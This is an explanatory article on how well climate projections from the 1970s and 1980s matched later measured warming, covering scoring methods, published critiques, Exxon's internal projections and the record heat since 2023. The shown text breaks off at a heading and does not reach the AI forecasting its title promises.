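# How Well Climate Projections from the 1970s and 1980s Held Up, and What That Says About Forecasting AI Decades Ahead

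## What were climate forecasters of the 1970s and 1980s trying to predict, and with what tools?

A climate projection is a calculation of how the Earth's climate will change if the things that drive it, above all the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air, follow a stated path. Scientists began publishing such calculations for global temperature around 1970, a little over a decade after continuous measurements of CO2 began in Hawaii and Antarctica. Most of the early projections came close to what thermometers later recorded. Few other forecasts reach decades ahead, give numbers and have a known outcome, so these projections are useful evidence for judging long-range forecasts in other fields, including artificial intelligence.

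The forecasters mostly tried to predict global mean surface temperature, the average across the whole planet near the ground and the sea surface. Early models commonly produced it, and it has one of the longest and most accurate measured records. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences convened nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney to judge how well anyone could project the effects of rising CO2. Their report, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), expressed confidence that global warming would be appreciable, but very little confidence in forecasts for particular regions.

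### How carbon dioxide warms the surface

The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates the same amount of energy back to space as infrared. James Hansen and colleagues explained in *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (1981) how this balance determines the surface temperature. Because the Earth reflects 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, it has to radiate at an average temperature of 255 kelvin (about −18°C) to stay in balance. The surface averages about 288 kelvin (15°C), and the 33-degree difference is the greenhouse effect. Water vapour, clouds and CO2 absorb most of the infrared that the ground emits, so the radiation that escapes to space comes on average from a height of about 6 kilometres. Air cools by about 5.5°C per kilometre of height, so the surface is about 33 degrees warmer than the air at that height.

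Extra CO2 raises the average height from which heat escapes to space, and the air there is colder. Colder air radiates less, so the planet takes in more energy than it gives off and warms until the two match again. Hansen and colleagues compared this to a leaky bucket under a steady inflow. If the holes shrink slightly, the water rises until the added pressure drives it out as fast as it comes in.

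Radiative forcing is the size of the initial imbalance, in watts per square metre. For CO2 the standard approximation is

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one, both in parts per million (ppm). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted the constant 5.35 in the IPCC's *Working Group I: The Scientific Basis* (2001). It gives a forcing 15 percent lower than the panel's earlier formula did. Because of the logarithm, only the ratio matters: going from 300 to 600 ppm has the same effect as going from 600 to 1,200. A doubling gives 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Charney's group, working two decades earlier, put it at about 4, give or take a quarter.

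Warming equals forcing divided by the feedback parameter, ΔT = ΔF / λ, where λ (lambda) is the extra energy the planet sheds for each degree it warms. If nothing but temperature changed, λ would be about 4 watts per square metre per degree, and a doubling of CO2 would warm the surface by about 1°C. But warmer air also holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and Charney and colleagues estimated that this alone halves λ and doubles the warming. Shrinking snow and ice expose darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. The effect of clouds was harder to estimate because more low cloud cools the surface while more high cloud probably warms it, and the group had no adequate observations to check the models against.

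The equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide once the oceans have caught up. Charney's group put it near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. Sherwood and colleagues (2020) supported that central estimate when they combined evidence from physical processes, measured warming and past climates into a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9°C.

### Why the ocean delays the warming

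Wind and waves keep roughly the top 100 metres of the ocean well mixed, and that layer warms within several years. The thermocline beneath it, where the water gets colder with depth, absorbs heat over decades. Charney's group suspected that earlier work had badly underestimated how much heat the thermocline could absorb, and Cess and Goldenberg (1981) joined a simple climate model to an ocean model to estimate how long the ocean would delay surface warming.

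While the deeper water is absorbing heat, the surface stays cooler than its eventual temperature. Climate scientists therefore use a second measure, the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when CO2 has doubled, by convention after rising 1 percent a year for about 70 years. It is always smaller than the equilibrium figure, and it matters more for a forecast a few decades long.

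For a worked example, we can use Hansen's 1981 paper, which puts CO2 at 293 ppm in 1880 and 335 ppm in 1980.

1. The ratio of the two concentrations is 1.143, and its natural logarithm is 0.134. Multiplied by 5.35, that gives a forcing of 0.72 watts per square metre.
2. Their model had an equilibrium sensitivity of 2.8°C, so λ is 3.7 / 2.8, or 1.32. Dividing 0.72 by 1.32 gives an eventual warming of 0.54°C. Their own calculation gave 0.5°C with the ocean left out.
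3. When they added the heat capacity of the mixed layer, the warming by 1980 fell to 0.4°C. When they also let heat pass into the thermocline, it fell to 0.25°C.

By the last of these figures, half of the warming expected from the CO2 already in the air had not yet appeared in 1980. A forcing of 0.72 is about 19 percent of the forcing from a doubling of CO2, so warming of 0.25 to 0.4°C corresponds to a transient response of very roughly 1.3 to 2.1°C. The model's equilibrium sensitivity was 2.8°C.

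### Three kinds of model

The simplest tool, the energy balance model, is more or less the arithmetic above repeated for each year. In 1969, Mikhail Budyko and William Sellers introduced versions that divide the Earth into bands of latitude and let the edge of the snow and ice move as the planet warms. But most forecasters of the 1970s used a form that represents the whole Earth with a single temperature, which requires the modeller to get the climate sensitivity from another source.

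The source was often a single-column model, which represents the atmosphere as one vertical stack of layers with globally averaged properties. Earlier researchers had tried to calculate the effect of CO2 from the energy balance at the ground alone, but their results were unstable. In *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, the climate scientist John Mitchell recalls that Fritz Möller's 1963 results varied so much with his assumptions that he came to doubt the whole theory. Möller had left out convection, the rising of warm air, which carries heat away from the ground and ties the ground's temperature to that of the air above.

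In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, calculated how the atmosphere's temperature changes with its CO2 level. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) describes how their model worked. It calculates how much radiation the water vapour, ozone and CO2 in each layer of the atmosphere absorb and emit. Wherever the temperature falls with height by more than 6.5°C per kilometre, the model moves heat upward until the rate is back at that limit. Relative humidity stays fixed, so warmer air holds more vapour. The calculation steps forward in time until outgoing and incoming energy balance. Manabe and Wetherald ran the model at different CO2 levels. Doubling CO2 from 300 to 600 ppm warmed the surface by 2.36°C, and halving it to 150 ppm cooled the surface by 2.28°C, according to the Royal Swedish Academy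 of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021). In the doubling run, the upper atmosphere cooled.

Holding relative humidity fixed, instead of the absolute amount of water vapour, roughly doubled the predicted warming, and later observations and models have supported that choice. The model was accurate partly by luck. Jeevanjee and colleagues note that it left out the feedbacks from clouds and from snow and ice, and that errors in its radiation code partly offset the omission.

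General circulation models are the most elaborate of the three. They divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculate how winds, heat and moisture move from cell to cell. Manabe and Wetherald published the first CO2 experiment with one in 1975. It covered a 120-degree slice of one hemisphere, with idealised land, no seasons and an ocean that could evaporate water but store no heat. Clouds are far smaller than a grid cell, so modellers had to represent them with rough rules, and two teams with different rules got different answers. Charney's group compared five such experiments, three from Manabe's laboratory and two from Hansen's at NASA. The global or hemispheric warming for a doubling of CO2 ranged from about 2 to 3.9°C. The group took 2°C as a low bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's runs, as a high one, then widened the range by half a degree at the bottom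 and a full degree at the top to get the well-known 1.5 to 4.5°C. It called the bounds "at best informed guesses", but drew confidence from the rough agreement between the complicated models and simple ones whose results it could explain from physics.

### From an emissions path to a temperature curve

The 1967 column model and the 1975 general circulation model each calculated a steady climate before and after a change in CO2, so neither produced a forecast for particular years. To project temperature over time, forecasters took a climate sensitivity from such experiments, put it into an energy balance model and added an assumption about future CO2.

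The geochemist Wallace Broecker (1975), in *Climatic Change: Are We on the Brink of a Pronounced Global Warming?*, calculated future warming almost by hand. He assumed that fuel burning would grow by 3 percent a year after 1975, bringing cumulative emissions to 1.67 trillion tons of CO2 by 2010, and that half of this would stay in the air, raising the concentration to 403 ppm. He then allowed 0.3°C for each 10 percent rise in concentration, based on the work of Manabe and Wetherald, which gave 1.1°C of CO2 warming since preindustrial times. His calculation assumed that temperature responded to CO2 immediately, with no ocean delay. He left out other greenhouse gases and aerosols (small airborne particles, which he called dust), but added a natural cycle of warming and cooling that he inferred from a Greenland ice core.

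The 1981 Hansen projections started with energy use. In the fast-growth case, demand rose by 4 percent a year until 2020 and more slowly after that; the slow-growth case halved those rates. Hansen's team combined each case with assumptions about which fuels would replace oil and gas, converted the result to CO2, and estimated the warming with an equation fitted to their column model, with an ocean attached. By 1988 the team could run a general circulation model through the coming decades under changing concentrations of several gases. Its grid cells measured 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, close to 900 kilometres from north to south, with nine layers of air, according to *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather 2017).

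All these methods required forecasters to judge how emissions would change, and the results depended heavily on that judgement. Charney and colleagues estimated that CO2 would double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing at 4 percent a year, 15 to 20 years later if it grew at 2 percent, and not until well into the twenty-second century if it stayed flat. They declined to say which was likely because they did not consider themselves competent to forecast the workings of human society.

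### Projections, hindcasts and later checks

Climate scientists distinguish a projection from a prediction. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, while a projection is a claim about what will happen if the causes follow a certain path, so a modeller who publishes three scenarios is not claiming that all three will come true. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, treat a projection as a prediction conditional on a forcing scenario. Broecker's abstract opens with such a condition, "If man-made dust is unimportant as a major cause of climatic change". A projection can therefore miss because emissions took another path or because the planet responded differently to the emissions that occurred, and the final temperature alone is not enough to tell which.

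There are also two ways to test a model against measurements. A hindcast runs the model over years that people have already observed, while a retrospective evaluation compares an old projection with what happened after publication. A hindcast is a much weaker test, as Hansen's 1981 paper shows. Hansen and his colleagues ran their model over the previous century with sensitivities of 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6°C, and for each they chose the rate of ocean mixing that best matched the record. All three fitted well because the choice of mixing rate could make up for the difference in sensitivity, so the match could not show whether the planet would warm modestly or four times as much. A retrospective evaluation is stronger because modellers cannot adjust a model to fit temperatures that nobody has yet measured.

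### A record that pointed the other way

In the early 1970s, temperature records gave little support to forecasts of warming. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) traces this evidence to the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell, who in 1963 combined records from nearly 200 weather stations. They showed temperatures rising from the 1880s to about 1940 and then falling. By the time he updated the series in 1972, scientists widely accepted the cooling but did not agree on its cause. Harsh winters in Asia and North America in 1972 and 1973 brought the cooling to public attention.

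Researchers did not find until the mid-1970s that the cooling was largely in the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the stations were, and that southern records showed warming. Hansen and colleagues estimated that northern latitudes cooled by about 0.5°C between 1940 and 1970. Their global average fell only slightly, and by 1980 it was almost back to its 1940 level.

Anyone who extended the recent temperature trend in 1970 or 1975 would have forecast further cooling. Broecker had to argue that a natural cooling was hiding the effect of CO2 and would soon end. He was less isolated than popular accounts suggest, since more papers predicted greenhouse warming than cooling, but no one could yet point to a warming under way.

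### The projections

Hausfather and colleagues searched the literature up to the early 1990s for papers that gave both a future temperature path and the CO2 path behind it. They found eleven, containing 14 projections. Manabe, J. Murray Mitchell and George Benton each published one in 1970. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider weighed the cooling effect of aerosols against the warming effect of CO2, and in 1972 John Sawyer of the UK Met Office gave a single figure for warming by 2000. Broecker's paper came in 1975 and one by the economist William Nordhaus in 1977. In 1981 Schneider and Starley Thompson, and separately Hansen's group, published projections that accounted for the ocean delaying warming. Hansen's 1988 paper was the first on the list to use a general circulation model for the projection itself. The latest paper on the list was Manabe and Ronald Stouffer's, from 1993.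 Hausfather and colleagues also examined the projections in the IPCC's reports, the first of which appeared in 1990.

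## How can a projection be scored fairly decades after it was made?

Researchers had already checked individual projections, such as Hansen's from 1988 and the IPCC's from 1990, but Hausfather and colleagues were the first to score all the early ones by the same rules. A fair score has to separate errors in the assumed emissions from errors in the climate model, and it needs a baseline to compare the error with. Critics have disputed how the team handled both.

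### Choosing the projections and the measurements

The team added one projection from each of the first three IPCC reports to the 14 from the early papers, for a total of 17. Each projection had to give temperatures for at least two points in time. The team left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years of measurements was too short a test.

Each projection was scored from its year of publication to 2017, the last year with estimates of past forcing, or to its own final year if that came earlier. Manabe's 1970 projection, for example, was scored from 1970 to 2000, and Nordhaus's from 1977 to 2017.

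Hausfather and Drake (2019) recalculated the old papers' forcing figures from published formulas and tables where possible. Where a paper had only a graph, they digitised it by measuring points along the printed curve and converting them to numbers using the scales on the axes. They put their data and code online. The economist Ross McKitrick reviewed this material and complained that some equations in the supplement were wrong and that the written method did not seem to match the code (McKitrick 2020). He did not think these errors affected any important result.

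The team used five records of measured temperature, from NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the UK's Hadley Centre with the University of East Anglia, the research group Berkeley Earth, and the researchers Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way. Nobody has directly measured total past forcing, so the team used 1,000 estimates of how it had changed, all informed by observations. Pairing each temperature record with each forcing estimate gives 5,000 possible versions of what the climate did.

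A projection counted as consistent with the measurements if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. When the measurements are noisy or cover few years, that interval is wide, so even a poor projection can pass.

### Warming per decade and warming per unit of forcing

The simpler yardstick is the temperature trend, the warming divided by the time it took:

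Trend = ΔT / Δt

The other is the implied transient climate response, or implied TCR, which is the warming divided by the change in forcing and scaled up to a doubling of CO2:

Implied TCR = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of CO2, and ΔF includes only human-caused forcing. Hausfather and colleagues left out volcanoes and the sun because temperature does not respond at once to a sudden jump in forcing. They plotted temperature against forcing, fitted a straight line and multiplied its slope by 3.7.

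An invented example shows why the two can disagree.

| | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 0.25°C | 0.20°C |
| Rise in forcing per decade | 0.50 W/m² | 0.40 W/m² |
| Implied TCR | 3.7 × 0.25 / 0.50 = 1.85°C | 3.7 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 1.85°C |

The projected trend is 25 percent too high, but the implied TCR is exactly right. The forecaster overestimated the forcing from emissions by 25 percent, and the model responded correctly to that forcing, so the miss is entirely input error. A model can also match the measured trend when its response is wrong. If a model projected 0.20°C per decade from a forcing of only 0.30 watts, its trend would match perfectly, but its implied TCR would be 2.5°C. The model would be too sensitive, and the forcing would be too small by enough to offset that error.

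Some critics regard the correction as an excuse. The science-policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. made this objection in the comments under *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, a 2019 blog post by Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's co-authors. Pielke agreed that nobody should fault a climate modeller for failing to foresee energy use or policy. But he argued that the way to allow for this is to pick the published scenario closest to what happened and compare its temperatures with the record, and that by this test Hansen's 1988 forecast was too warm. Another reader replied that if a doctor estimates the cancer risk from smoking one pack of cigarettes a day and from smoking two, the estimates don't become wrong when the patient smokes one and a half.

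The reader's reply works if the question is whether the model was sound, and picking the nearest scenario does not settle that when none of the scenarios was very near. But for someone who planned sea walls around the projected temperature, the trend is the right score, because the projection was 25 percent too high whatever the reason. It makes sense to report both scores.

### The skill score

A 25 percent error may be good or bad, depending on how hard the quantity was to forecast. Weather forecasters deal with this by comparing their errors with those of a simple rule that anyone could apply, called the benchmark forecast. Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, applied the idea to an early climate forecast and found that it had skill. Hausfather and colleagues followed her approach, with "no change in temperature" as the benchmark:

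Skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of the benchmark)

They used root-mean-square errors, which for a single pair of trends equal the size of the gap between them. In the example, the projection missed by 0.05°C per decade. A forecast of no change would have missed by the full 0.20°C. The skill score for the trend is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 0.75, and for implied TCR it is 1.

A projection scores zero if it shows no warming or twice the warming that occurred. Projections of cooling, or of more than twice the observed warming, score below zero. The same error lowers the score more when the planet has warmed less. If the measured trend had been only 0.05°C per decade, a projection that missed by 0.05°C per decade would have scored zero.

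### Where the scores are uncertain

The early models gave air temperature everywhere, while the temperature records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface. In models, trends calculated the mixed way are about 7 percent lower, give or take 5, than trends in air temperature alone, so the old projections look slightly too warm next to the records. The early papers lack the separate sea temperatures needed to correct for this. Taking 7 percent off the 0.25°C in the example would raise its skill score from 0.75 to about 0.84.

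Uncertainty about past forcing is a larger problem. Schmidt attributes most of the remaining uncertainty to aerosols, and adds that a watt of forcing from one cause may not warm the surface as much as a watt from another. Suppose the measured forcing in the example could have been anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50 watts per decade. The implied TCR of the real climate would then lie between about 1.5 and 2.5°C, and any model inside that range would be difficult to reject. Implied TCR is a better test of a model's physics than the temperature trend, but its observed value is less certain.

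According to RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists, internal variability dominates a projection's error at first and then averages out, while errors from the model and the assumed emissions grow with time. For example, the skill score for the IPCC's 2001 projection has a median of 0.81, but with only 16 years of data, its uncertainty range runs from 0.15 to 0.98.

Even over three decades, an unusual event near the start may distort the measured trend. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 temporarily cooled the planet, which made the trend from 1988 to 2017 steeper. When McKitrick removed the estimated effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the trend fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade. Against 0.15, the example's projection of 0.25 would score only 0.33. By his own test, though, the two trends were not significantly different, and the adjustment made almost no difference to periods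 that began after 1995.

Implied TCR also assumes that temperature rises in a straight line with forcing, which is reasonable only while forcing grows steadily. Suppose forcing rises by 0.40 watts over ten years, the surface warms by 0.20°C, and forcing then stops rising. Because the ocean is still warming in response, the surface might warm by another 0.10°C over the next decade. The implied TCR would climb from 1.85 to about 2.8°C, although the model had not changed. This happened with one of Hansen's 1988 scenarios, in which forcing is roughly constant after 2000, and Schmidt accepts that the correction does not work well there. Forcing that rises very fast lowers the implied TCR instead. Most of the other projections had forcing that grew within 1.3 times the estimated real rate, so the assumption is fairly safe for them.

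McKitrick's main objection is statistical. He argues that temperature scatters around a trend, whereas forcing drifts without returning to any fixed line, so fitting one directly to the other can make the result look more precise than it is. For the projections from 1988 onwards, he compared year-to-year changes instead. The models still did not differ significantly from the measurements, but the ranges were so wide that they included zero and negative values, and he concluded that the data were too short to estimate TCR at all. He conceded that his method "wipes out a lot of information". That information includes the slow rise of temperature and forcing together, which is what TCR describes. His criticism is a good reason to doubt the narrow published ranges, especially for the later projections, but it does not give a better estimate.

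### What should a projection have to beat?

The argument over benchmarks began before the 2020 study. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, specialists in forecasting methods, argued that climate scientists had ignored decades of research on what makes forecasts accurate. For *Global Warming* (2007), they asked 240 experts for the most credible long-term temperature forecasts. Most of the 51 useful replies pointed to the IPCC. They then audited the chapter on model evaluation in its 2007 report against a checklist of 140 forecasting principles that Armstrong had helped to compile. Each rated the chapter separately before they compared notes. They found enough information to judge 89 of the principles and concluded that the IPCC's procedures violated 72 of those.

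Their principles included keeping methods simple, not treating a good fit to the past as evidence of accuracy, and testing forecasts on data the forecaster had not used. They argued that when uncertainty is high, attempts to improve on "no change" tend to make a forecast worse. They considered the uncertainty about global temperature extremely high, so they saw no more reason to believe a forecast of warming than one of cooling until someone showed that the models could beat "no change".

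Within weeks of the audit's first circulation, RealClimate's *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007) replied that IPCC projections had already done better than "no change". It added that modellers did test their models on unfamiliar data, including the climates of the distant past and the cooling after Pinatubo, which they had forecast in advance. It also denied that the models use the history of temperature changes to make their projections, a denial that is a little too strong as a general rule. Hausfather and colleagues accept that hindcasts are not always independent of model tuning, and Hansen's 1981 team had chosen its ocean mixing rates to match the temperature record. Green and Armstrong were right to insist on a test against later data. But in this case later measurements could show whether the forecasts were accurate, which a checklist of procedures cannot do.

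Two years later they tried such a test with the astrophysicist Willie Soon, in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making* (Green, Armstrong and Soon 2009). They used each year's temperature since 1850 as the forecast for every year up to a century ahead. On average, this "no change" forecast missed by only 0.18°C after 20 years and 0.24°C after 50. They then tested the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03°C of warming a year. Between 1992 and 2008, its total error was 0.84 to 1.82 times that of "no change", depending on the temperature record and the method of comparison. When they applied the same rate to 1851–1975, its errors were more than seven times those of "no change".

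The result for 1851–1975 is the most striking, but that test applied the IPCC's rate to a period with far less industry than the rate assumed. At an implied TCR of 1.85°C, warming of 0.3°C per decade requires forcing to rise by about 0.6 watts per square metre per decade. Going by the concentrations in Hansen's 1981 paper, CO2 added roughly 0.07 per decade between 1880 and 1980. A physical model given the right forcing would also have projected slow warming for 1851–1975. The test for 1992–2008 was fair but short, and its results were mixed.

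Forecasts of no change have done badly since. McKitrick, a critic of the models, rejected a zero trend for 1988–2017 by a very wide margin, even after removing the effects of volcanoes and El Niño. With warming of 0.20°C per decade, a no-change forecast made in 1988 would have been almost 0.6°C too low by 2017, more than twice the average 50-year error that Green and colleagues had calculated from the past. Green and colleagues also forecast that every remaining year of this century would be within 0.5°C of 2008, but in NASA's record 2023 and 2024 were each more than 0.5°C warmer. All the projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored had median skill above zero, so they did better than the no-change benchmark that Green and Armstrong had asked for.

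A tougher benchmark would be a statistical extrapolation of past temperatures. *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, a working paper that builds on Green's tests, reports that *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011) found six extrapolation methods that all beat the complex models' "business as usual" projections over the 20 years to 2007. Suckling and Smith (2013) found that a set of decade-long hindcasts from climate models had no significant advantage over a statistical model built from past observations. Hargreaves and Annan (2014) explain in *Can we trust climate models?* that a decade is too long for a forecast to benefit much from knowing today's weather and too short for the effect of greenhouse gases to stand out clearly. They also warn that there have been very few real tests over longer periods.

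The choice of benchmark can change whether a projection appears skillful. Suppose that in the invented example the planet had already been warming by 0.17°C per decade when the paper came out. Extending that trend would have missed by 0.03°C per decade, while the projection missed by 0.05°C, so the projection's skill score would drop from 0.75 to about −0.7. A forecaster in 2001 could have extended a trend like that, but in 1970 the record showed slight cooling, and extending it would have done worse than assuming no change. A score above zero against a no-change benchmark is therefore much better evidence of skill for the projections of the 1970s than for later ones.

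## How close did the projected warming come to what was measured?

Of the 13 scored projections published between 1970 and 1988, ten had a warming rate within about a third of the measured rate. The table gives the median skill scores that Hausfather and colleagues calculated, and its last column gives the result of their consistency test on warming over time.

| Projection | Years scored | Skill, warming over time | Skill, implied TCR | Warming over time |
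|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 | Consistent |
| J. Murray Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Consistent |
| Benton 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 | 0.63 | Consistent |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Too cool |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Consistent |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 | Consistent |
| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Too warm |
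| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 | 0.82 | Too warm |
| Hansen 1981, fast growth | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 | Consistent |
| Hansen 1981, slow growth | 1981–2017 | 0.77 | 0.87 | Too cool |
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 | Too warm |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 | Too warm |
| Hansen 1988, scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 | Too cool |

Of all 17 projections, including the four later ones that the table leaves out, ten agreed with the measurements on warming over time, and 14 agreed on implied TCR. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, so a typical projection missed the measured rate by a little under a third. With the planet warming by 0.2°C per decade, that is an error of about 0.06°C per decade.

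### Which ran warm and which ran cool

The skill scores use "no change" as the benchmark, so subtracting a score from 1 gives roughly the error as a share of the measured warming. On that basis, Nordhaus projected warming about a third faster than measured, and Schneider and Thompson about a quarter faster. Hansen's 1988 scenario A was about 60 percent too fast, and scenario B, which he considered the most plausible, was 54 percent too fast.

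Three projections showed too little warming. Hansen's 1981 slow-growth case warmed about a quarter too slowly, and his 1988 scenario C about a third too slowly. Rasool and Schneider projected only about a fifth of the warming that occurred, because their model had an unusually low climate sensitivity. Four other projections were too warm, and Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

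The IPCC's 1990 projection passed the consistency test with a skill score of 0.63, while Schneider and Thompson's failed with a higher score of 0.76, because the IPCC's was tested against nine fewer years of measurements. The skill scores are therefore more informative than how many projections passed.

When judged by implied TCR, the four projections that ran too warm all became consistent with the measurements, and so did Hansen's slow-growth case. Three projections failed this test. Rasool and Schneider's response was too weak, while the responses in Mitchell's projection and Hansen's scenario C were too strong.

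In the table, the seven projections from the 1970s average 0.72 on warming over time and 0.62 on implied TCR, while the six from the 1980s average 0.66 and 0.72. The later papers represented the planet's response better but forecast the temperature slightly worse. Several of the 1970s projections succeeded partly because errors cancelled, since their models ignored how the ocean delays warming and also left out every greenhouse gas except CO2.

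The 17 projections are also not independent of one another. They come from 14 publications, and many of the early forecasters took their estimate of climate sensitivity from Manabe's laboratory. If Manabe and Wetherald had been badly wrong about it, several of the projections would have failed together.

### Hansen's 1981 projection and the first IPCC report

Hansen's fast-growth case from 1981 has the highest trend score of any projection, 0.93, meaning it missed the measured warming rate over 36 years by about 7 percent. That close match was partly luck, because its implied transient climate response (TCR) was off by about 26 percent and its forcing fell outside the range of estimates for what occurred. The slow-growth case has a lower trend score but a better score for implied TCR, 0.87.

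The IPCC's 1990 projection is a clearer case of input error. Its forcing rose 55 percent faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, and its warming was roughly 37 percent too fast, judging by its skill score. Dividing 1.37 by 1.55 gives 0.88, so the model warmed about 12 percent less per unit of forcing than the real climate did. With the right forcing, it would have projected slightly too little warming, although critics have cited it as evidence that the models exaggerate.

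### Exxon's internal projections

The oil company Exxon employed its own climate scientists in these years, and their forecasts provide a second sample. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists for projections that gave both a future temperature path and the CO2 path behind it. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five papers. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of these, usually with academic co-authors. The other four came from outside research that the scientists had reported to managers or cited.

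The team scored each projection from its publication to 2019, using Hausfather and colleagues' two measures and the same "no change" benchmark. Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with the measurements on warming over time, and 12 were consistent on implied TCR. The skill score averaged 0.67 on both measures, compared with 0.69 for the academic and government projections. The models that Exxon's scientists built or ran averaged 0.72 on warming over time and 0.75 on implied TCR. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for the academic projections.

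Individual results varied more than the averages suggest. The central case of a 1985 paper by Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery scored 0.99 on warming over time. A projection that an Exxon scientist showed to managers in 1977 overstated the rate of warming so much that it scored below zero on both measures. A 1982 projection for Exxon's management scored 0.82 on warming over time but only 0.37 on implied TCR. Supran and colleagues reported that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, and the range comes from two ways of counting. The lower figure is ten of 16 projections. The higher figure is ten of 12, which they got by treating each graph as a single projection even when it showed high, middle and low cases.

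Eleven Exxon documents from 1979 to 1985 also included estimates of when human-caused warming would become distinguishable from natural ups and downs. The median estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence. In public, the company continued to question whether anyone could forecast the climate. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 ppm of CO2 would differ from those of 450 because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference in warming between those two concentrations at 1.3°C.

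Exxon disputed the conclusion that people drew from the study. Its spokesperson Todd Spitler told reporters that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed, according to Scientific American's *Exxon’s Own Models Predicted Global Warming—It Ignored Them*. Cowboy State Daily's *Professor Says Flawed ‘Exxon Knew’ Study Designed To Make Money Off Litigation* (2023) collected other objections. Pielke argued that the models were public and so could hardly prove secret knowledge, and that the methods left room for "play". A spokesperson for Energy in Depth, an industry campaign group, complained that the researchers were judging old work with hindsight. She also pointed out that Oreskes had consulted for a law firm that was suing oil companies. The firm said Oreskes had worked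 3.5 hours for it in 2017, and the researchers wrote that the consulting had no role in the study.

These objections concern what Exxon owed the public, and none of the critics offered different scores. Pielke's point does limit what the study adds about forecasting. Exxon's scientists used the same kind of simple energy balance model as everyone else and often worked with the same colleagues, and two of the projections were also in Hausfather and colleagues' set. Their results show that competent modellers using the standard physics tended to get similar answers, but they don't independently confirm that physics.

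### The record heat since 2023

Both studies stopped before the hottest years on record. In 2024 the global average exceeded the 1850–1900 level by more than 1.5°C for the first time. Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026), which combines eight temperature records, puts 2025 at 1.44°C above that level, effectively tied with 2023 as the second-warmest year. The figure for the first nine months of 2026 was 1.47°C, according to the World Meteorological Organization's release *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026).

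Forecasts for the whole of 2026 differ because the temperature records differ. Hausfather (2026) projected 1.52°C in his November *State of the climate* and gave 2026 a 67 percent chance of being warmer than 2024 in an average of six records. The odds ranged from 97 percent in Berkeley Earth's record to less than 20 percent in that of Copernicus, the EU's climate service. A very strong El Niño, the warm phase of a natural cycle in the Pacific, is driving this year's heat and will have its largest effect in 2027, for which he projected 1.7°C.

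Recent hot years have moved the measured trend closer to the projections that were too warm. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* gives a warming rate of 0.23°C per decade from 1984 to 2025 in NASA's record, compared with McKitrick's figure of 0.20 for 1988 to 2017. Hansen's 1988 scenario B projected 0.29 for 1984 to 2025, so it now looks more accurate than it did in 2017, while the projections that were too cool look less accurate. But the heat at the end of the newer period steepened its trend, much as the Pinatubo eruption steepened the older one.

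Hausfather attributes the heat of 2023 to 2025 to rising greenhouse gases, falling emissions of sulphur dioxide (which forms cooling aerosols), a strong El Niño and a peak in the sun's 11-year cycle. He estimates that El Niño warmed 2024 by about 0.12°C and that La Niña, the opposite phase, cooled 2025 by about 0.05°C. Berkeley Earth's researchers calculated that greenhouse gases and natural variation alone had a less than one in 100 chance of producing three such years, so something else probably contributed.

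Forecasters did not predict the jump even a few months ahead. At the start of 2023, the leading groups' predictions for that year were notably too low. In January 2026 Hausfather expected about 1.4°C for the year, and by November he expected 1.52°C. The 0.12°C difference equals five or six years of warming at the long-term rate. Because such swings largely average out over 30 years, forecasters could predict warming over decades fairly well and still struggle to predict the next year's temperature.

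### Has warming sped up?

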